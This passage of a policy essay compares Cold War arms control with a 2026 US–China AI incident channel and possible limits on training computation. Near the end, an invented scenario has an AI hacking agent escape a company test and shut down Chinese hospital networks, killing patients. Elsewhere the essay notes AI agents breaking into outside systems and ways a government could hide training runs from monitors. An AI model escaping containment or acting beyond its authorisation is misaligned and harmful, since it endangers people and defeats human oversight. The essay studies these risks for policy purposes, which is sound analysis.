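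No official nuclear power has openly tested since the mid-1990s, and the most recent test was North Korea's in 2017. In Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, warned that if one major power resumed testing, others would very likely follow. The halt has no legal force that would slow them. The Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to approve the comprehensive test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

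### The missile limits

The first SALT limits on launchers expired in October 1977 and SALT II never became law, but both governments said they would keep to the agreed limits. Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired a submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles so that a new submarine could go to sea without breaking the ceiling of 1,200 MIRVed missiles.

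By then the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking other parts of SALT II, including the rule that allowed each side only one new type of light land-based missile. Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be guided by the SALT limits. On 28 November the US Air Force put its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service, which took the United States above the treaty's limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers.

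The ABM Treaty lasted longer, despite a serious Soviet breach. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of miles inside the Soviet border and did not face outwards as the treaty required. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Reagan had meanwhile started a large research programme on missile defence and claimed that the treaty allowed more testing than the Senate had understood in 1972.

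The treaty survived both disputes. The United States later left it lawfully, when relations with Moscow were fairly good. In 1999 Congress had made it national policy to build a defence of the whole country against a limited missile attack, but the treaty prohibited such a defence. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, citing threats from terrorists and from states such as North Korea. Putin called the decision a mistake but did not treat it as a threat. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II. That 1993 treaty would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it had never come into force.

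### The end of New START

The last treaty in this line was New START, signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026)). Unlike SALT, it counted warheads and allowed on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and NATO were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to respect the numerical limits. From then on Russia also withheld the required data, so each government had to take the other's word more than the treaty was meant to require (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

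New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump did not commit himself, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. DiNanno said that prolonging a treaty with only one nuclear power would not have served American interests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he wanted a new agreement that covered every type of Russian nuclear weapon and the growth of China's arsenal. China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants to include Britain and France.

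It is uncertain whether the two sides agreed on anything to replace New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, discussed a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months. Neither government published such a deal. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. But on the day the treaty expired, the two militaries agreed to restore high-level contacts suspended since 2021.

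On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war could not be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on limiting weapons. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with Washington alone or with China as well. But Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reported that he called the declaration's wording a possible starting point.

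Outside estimates put each country's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700. This is above the limit set by New START, which has now expired, but it is not evidence of cheating, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Without inspections, though, either government could load more warheads onto its existing missiles, and the other could not be sure whether it had, because satellites still cannot count the warheads on a missile.

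### A treaty in force and a secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Sponsored by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, it opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States gave up little by joining. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can veto any action.

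The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Together with the military's laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

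In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. When Washington asked for an explanation the next year, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Some respected American scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible at the time, but Meselson's team later visited the city and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

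The Biological Weapons Convention has stayed in force. Governments negotiated for years on inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. Since 2021 the US State Department has accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2022 Russia used the convention's complaint procedure to accuse Ukraine and the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China supported its call for a Security Council investigation.

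Satellites were little help in checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look the same from above. Other governments learned more from an anthrax leak and a defector than from the treaty's own procedures. Moscow had no reason to leave a treaty it could break without being caught, and membership helped hide what it was doing.

### Testing the explanations

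A measure that demands little is easy to leave in place, but someone must also find it useful. The hotline, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and the naval rules did not require either side to give up a weapon, which seems the most natural explanation for their survival. But the Basic Principles demanded just as little, and they hardly mattered after 1973. The halt to nuclear testing, meanwhile, has survived for more than 30 years although it denies weapons laboratories their most direct experiment.

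How easily other countries could detect violations helps explain which promises governments kept. Other countries would quickly detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union could hide anthrax in a factory. The current dispute over underground tests also concerns explosions too small for foreign instruments to identify. Ease of detection is much less useful for predicting which treaties lasted. The ABM Treaty was easy to monitor, as the Krasnoyarsk case showed, but the United States still withdrew from it. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force despite being almost impossible to monitor.

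The ABM Treaty is also the clearest exception to the idea that agreements last if they have no expiry date. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date either, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, originally had a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Whether an agreement continues when nobody acts seems to matter more than the length of its term. The naval agreement runs for only three years at a time, but it continues unless a government objects. New START ended because the two governments did not agree on a replacement, and neither had to take the blame for leaving.

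The need for Senate approval did more to keep treaties from taking effect than to end existing ones. It blocked SALT II and the comprehensive test ban. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, all of which are still in force. It also approved the ABM Treaty, by 88 votes to 2, but Bush later withdrew without asking the Senate. Governments sometimes showed restraint without a binding treaty. They observed the SALT limits for nine years after the first agreement expired, and Russia said it respected New START's ceilings for three years after suspending the treaty.

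The naval agreement worked better because professionals used it, and the staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have kept exchanging notices through very bad periods in relations. The ABM Treaty also had specialists, in the Standing Consultative Commission, but they could not help once the United States wanted a missile defence that the treaty prohibited. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has lasted without a staff.

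Several measures may have lasted because they were not linked to other disputes. American and Soviet naval officers still met after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Russia continued its launch notices during the war in Ukraine even though it ended New START inspections because of that war. This explanation fits the SALT limits less well. The invasion of Afghanistan stopped the Senate from considering SALT II, yet both sides went on observing most of the treaty for years. Hostility over another issue cannot explain the end of the ABM Treaty, because Bush and Putin were cooperating against terrorism at the time.

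### How much eleven cases can show

Eleven measures are too few to distinguish among six explanations, especially when only two of the measures ended. If four of the eleven share a feature that has no effect on survival, the chance that both measures that ended are among those four is 4/11 × 3/10, or about 11%. Someone who tries six such features, all unrelated to each other, has about an even chance of finding at least one that seems to explain why both measures ended.

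The cases are not independent either, because the same two governments made all of these agreements, often with the same negotiators, and the end of one affected others. The table also leaves out proposals that the two sides never signed. The results depend on the definition of survival as well. If it means that both sides kept their promises, the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a failure instead of a success.

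Sceptics can object that the measures which lasted were those that constrained the superpowers least, and the table strongly supports this. The ABM Treaty, the SALT limits, the 1987 missile treaty and New START all restricted weapons both militaries considered important, and all are gone. Most of the surviving measures regulate communication, conduct or weapons that neither side badly wanted.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the later halt to all nuclear testing are the main exceptions. The treaty banned atmospheric tests that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted, although underground testing made up for much of the loss. The later halt ended underground tests too, and it held through three decades in which the United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads. Computer simulations and small experiments have reduced the need for tests, but officials in both countries are threatening to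 resume them, which suggests they still see value in testing.

A limit can constrain a government more at some times than at others. The ABM Treaty barely constrained the United States in 1976, when it gave up its one missile defence site as poor value. By 2001 the same limits blocked a programme that Congress and the president both wanted.

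## The record as a model for an agreement after an AI incident

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. So far, the two governments have agreed on measures that help rivals communicate without limiting what they build, the kind that mostly lasted between Washington and Moscow. Some writers have used the history of US–Soviet arms control to judge what such a channel can do and whether limits on AI could follow.

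### What the two governments agreed

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's dangers and advantages, and said the two countries would also set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's English text is nearly identical, but uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

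The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). What each side would tell the other is also unclear (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement is therefore closer to the 1963 hotline memorandum, which left "emergency" undefined, than to the 1971 agreement, which required the two sides to report nuclear accidents.

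Neither government accepted a limit on its AI work. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might matter as much as the AI incident channel if an accident involved a military system.

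In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. His account of the channel comes closer to a duty to report than the published Chinese wording does.

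Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

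Bessent also told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had put in writing a narrower understanding on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

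The two governments have yet to decide which actions are "major" and how much a human must do, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Basic Principles of 1972 had a similar weakness, since each side could endorse "restraint" and keep its own idea of what it meant. The test moratorium of 1958 was also unwritten, but it covered explosions, which foreign instruments could often detect. Another country probably couldn't tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

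### What writers take from the Cold War

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) judges the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

This seems the right standard for the channel. It would not slow the AI race, but the hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race either, and it still helped Johnson explain American aircraft movements to Kosygin in 1967. Lonergan also identifies a difficulty that the hotline did not have. Beijing worries that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule as well as international security, so it might want "incident" to cover an American system that spreads political material in China. Washington would be unlikely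 to accept that. The example is an inference from her point, and Beijing has not publicly asked for such a definition.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, looks beyond communication to verification. He starts from the 1963 inspection dispute, when Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. In his view, both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not products of seismology.

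Daley then imagines an agreement on training runs, the long computations in which developers build an AI model on thousands of specialised chips. The United States and China would have to declare any run above a set amount of computation in advance and allow monitoring. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Developers could still train models as large as they liked, but neither government could easily surprise the other.

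Daley argues that solving one verification problem in such an agreement can make another worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes valuable secrets, while hiding those secrets leaves more doubt. Better AI analysis of the records would catch more cheating, but inspectors could also use it to learn things the agreement was not meant to reveal. Domestic opponents could then point to any remaining doubt and demand more access. Daley bases his argument about access on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a rival can exploit what it sees during an inspection.

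The test ban talks support most of this, since Khrushchev feared spies and conservative senators wanted an ironclad system. The argument is still a prediction for AI, because no two rival states have tried to monitor each other's training runs. Daley also mentions chips that use cryptography to certify how their owners have used them without disclosing the training process, which might weaken the conflict between access and secrecy.

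The sealed "black boxes" that Mikoyan proposed in 1962 had a similar purpose. With certified chips, however, governments might argue more about who made the device than about what it could detect. China could suspect that an American-designed chip was being used to spy, and the United States could suspect that a Chinese one produced false certificates.

Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which reviewed how states had verified three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control had managed. Governments would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once leaders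 wanted to.

Baker's advice to start early fits the history of the test ban well, since a draft was ready when Khrushchev decided he wanted a treaty. But that treaty needed no inspectors, and there is no example from those years of two governments quickly closing the gaps in an intrusive verification system after a scare.

### Where the comparison is weak

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, but private companies develop most advanced AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A company may have commercial and legal reasons to delay reporting. Private development worsens a problem that already existed under state ownership. Maultsby's flight and the events on B-59 in 1962 showed that leaders did not always know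 what was happening.

AI is also harder to count than missiles. A silo takes months to dig, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it like any other file. Daley therefore concentrates on data centres and their power supplies, which are visible. But a company can rent chips in another country. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A count of the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies use abroad, and Daley accepts that a real agreement would need help from the countries that host them.

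The closest Cold War parallel may be the Soviet biological weapons programme, which analysts could not distinguish from civilian work in satellite images. A data centre training a dangerous model could look the same as one serving ordinary customers. The parallel has limits, because a large data centre leaves electronic records and uses a lot of electricity, whereas a few people can grow anthrax in a small building.

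The United States and China have not accepted parity in AI. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. An agreement on equal limits would disappoint both countries. But Washington and Moscow were far from parity when they agreed on the hotline and the test ban. They needed parity only for the missile limits of 1972. The lack of parity in AI is therefore a stronger argument against a ceiling on development than against a channel for communicating about incidents.

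Daley raises a more serious difficulty. If a large enough lead in AI gave a country a lasting and decisive advantage, that country would lose by giving its rival any warning. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, but the difficulty arises even if political leaders only believe it is. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

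If Green and Maurer are right about SALT, American leaders in 1972 also wanted an advantage over their rival. They still signed, but left out MIRVs, where they were ahead. A government that expects to win the AI race might likewise agree to limit only things it does not need.

Finally, no single scare has involved both Trump and Xi. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into outside computer systems, including an AI platform and an Australian government health portal. The break-ins alarmed many people, but neither leader spent days wondering whether the other was about to attack, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had.

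Governments may not need a crisis to reach such agreements. France and Britain set up direct lines to Moscow in the 1960s without a crisis like the Cuban one, and Washington and Beijing agreed on the AI incident channel without one. The Cuban crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than its contents. A shared scare could therefore hasten limits on AI, but it might also delay them, as the U-2 incident of May 1960 delayed the test ban.

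Trade and AI are already linked. Washington announced its chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The meeting went ahead and both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, so neither has made the AI talks depend on the chip dispute. Keeping the two issues separate would be harder in talks on limiting computation, because inspectors would have to count the same chips that are in dispute.

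### A hypothetical incident

The following case is invented, and the conclusions from it are inferences. An AI agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down computers at several Chinese hospitals, and patients die. For several days Beijing cannot tell whether the cause is an accident, a criminal group or an attack by the US government. After the emergency, the two governments consider a duty to report incidents, a ban limited to activity that the other side can observe from outside, and a ceiling on the computation used to train a model.

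#### A duty to report

The company would have to discover what its agent had done and tell Washington. American officials would then have to decide whether the incident met the agreed threshold and send Beijing a usable message. Suppose the company needs two days to trace the intrusion to its own agent and another day to report it, and officials take 12 hours to decide. Beijing would then hear after about 84 hours if the message took ten minutes to arrive, and after 94 hours if it took ten hours. A fast channel would help much less than a law requiring companies to monitor their agents and report quickly.

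The experts VOA interviewed suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's standard might require Washington to report the escape before the agent reached a hospital, while Chan's would allow it to wait until the harm was clear.

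The lower threshold would produce more false alarms and reveal more about American companies, but it would also give the staff practice, as routine notices do at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Beijing would have more reason to believe a report about hospitals if earlier reports of minor accidents had been accurate. In 1979, by contrast, Carter's hotline message about the Soviet brigade in Cuba did not convince Brezhnev.

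The greatest threat to this duty is the weakness of the 1971 agreement, which let the government that had the accident decide whether to report it. Washington might hesitate to report because a full explanation would reveal how the agent entered the hospitals' networks, and others could use the same method. Triolo says that how long the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government might also lie, as Moscow did about the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

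Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. A duty to report would help little against an attack, since the attacker would not report it honestly. In the hypothetical case, though, an early American message would at least give Beijing a claim to check before retaliating.

#### A ban on visible activity

The two governments could follow the example of the Limited Test Ban Treaty and prohibit only what each could detect from outside. For example, they might forbid companies to test hacking agents on any system connected to the public internet but still allow tests in closed laboratories. If an agent broke into a foreign network, its victims might find traces there, so neither government would need inspectors in the other's laboratories.

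A ban of this kind would require a reliable way to trace an intrusion to its source. Radioactive debris showed that someone had tested a bomb, and few countries could have done it. But many companies, criminals and intelligence services can break into a hospital's network, and an AI agent can falsify the records of its actions. The governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence to exchange.

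An agreement would also have to deal with espionage. American and Soviet naval officers could agree on rules because each navy accepted that the other would keep watching it. Washington and Beijing would probably want to keep spying through computer networks, so they might have to limit the ban to damaging certain targets, such as hospitals and power stations. A narrower ban would be easier to accept but would make violations easier to excuse.

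The main danger is that the ban would repeat a Cold War failure, the move to underground nuclear testing after 1963. AI companies could develop more powerful hacking agents in closed laboratories while the public saw fewer incidents and lost interest. The ban could still be worth having if it kept dangerous experiments away from hospitals, just as the test ban was worth having because it reduced fallout. But a laboratory's isolation can fail, and the agent in the hypothetical case escaped from a test.

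#### A ceiling on computation

A ceiling on training runs would require much more. Suppose the two governments prohibit any run that uses more than 10²⁷ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a company would need about 116,000 chips to reach the ceiling in that time. At roughly a kilowatt each, the chips would use about 116 megawatts, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

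The company could try to hide the run by dividing it among ten sites with about 11,600 chips each, or by using 29,000 chips for 400 days. Both methods would be less convenient, but each site would look more like an ordinary data centre. Photographs alone could not expose such a run. Inspectors would need lists of chips, records of their use and some right to visit, so the ceiling would require almost everything in Daley's imagined agreement. Negotiators would also face a new version of the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

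Even perfect verification would not solve the MIRV problem, in which governments obeyed a limit on launchers but put more warheads on each missile. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. After three years, a company could stay under the ceiling on training computation and train a model that would have needed eight times the permitted amount at the start. Developers can also improve a trained model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training would not count. The governments would have to lower the ceiling regularly, or agree at the start on a schedule that lowered it automatically.

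The unequal starting positions would also cause trouble. If Trump is right about a one-year lead and the ceiling equals the largest American run, Chinese companies could keep increasing the size of their runs for about a year while American companies could not, and Washington would be giving up its lead. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union have more launchers because it had more warheads and bombers itself. Beijing might offer some other compensation, or Washington might offer access to chips in return for a lower ceiling. Congress could then attach its own conditions, as Jackson did to the trade agreements of 1972.

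A government could also withdraw from the agreement, as the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty when it wanted a missile defence that the treaty prohibited. If the agreement required three months' notice and the chips were ready, the government could complete a 100-day training run for a prohibited model about 190 days after announcing its withdrawal. Its rival could use the notice period to prepare its own run. If a government cheated secretly, its rival would get no such warning, and monitors would have to detect the run within 100 days, far less time than satellites had to spot a new missile silo.

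A ceiling on training computation might not have prevented the hospital deaths. The agent could have come from a model trained with far less than the treaty allowed, and the company's mistake was in how it tested the agent.
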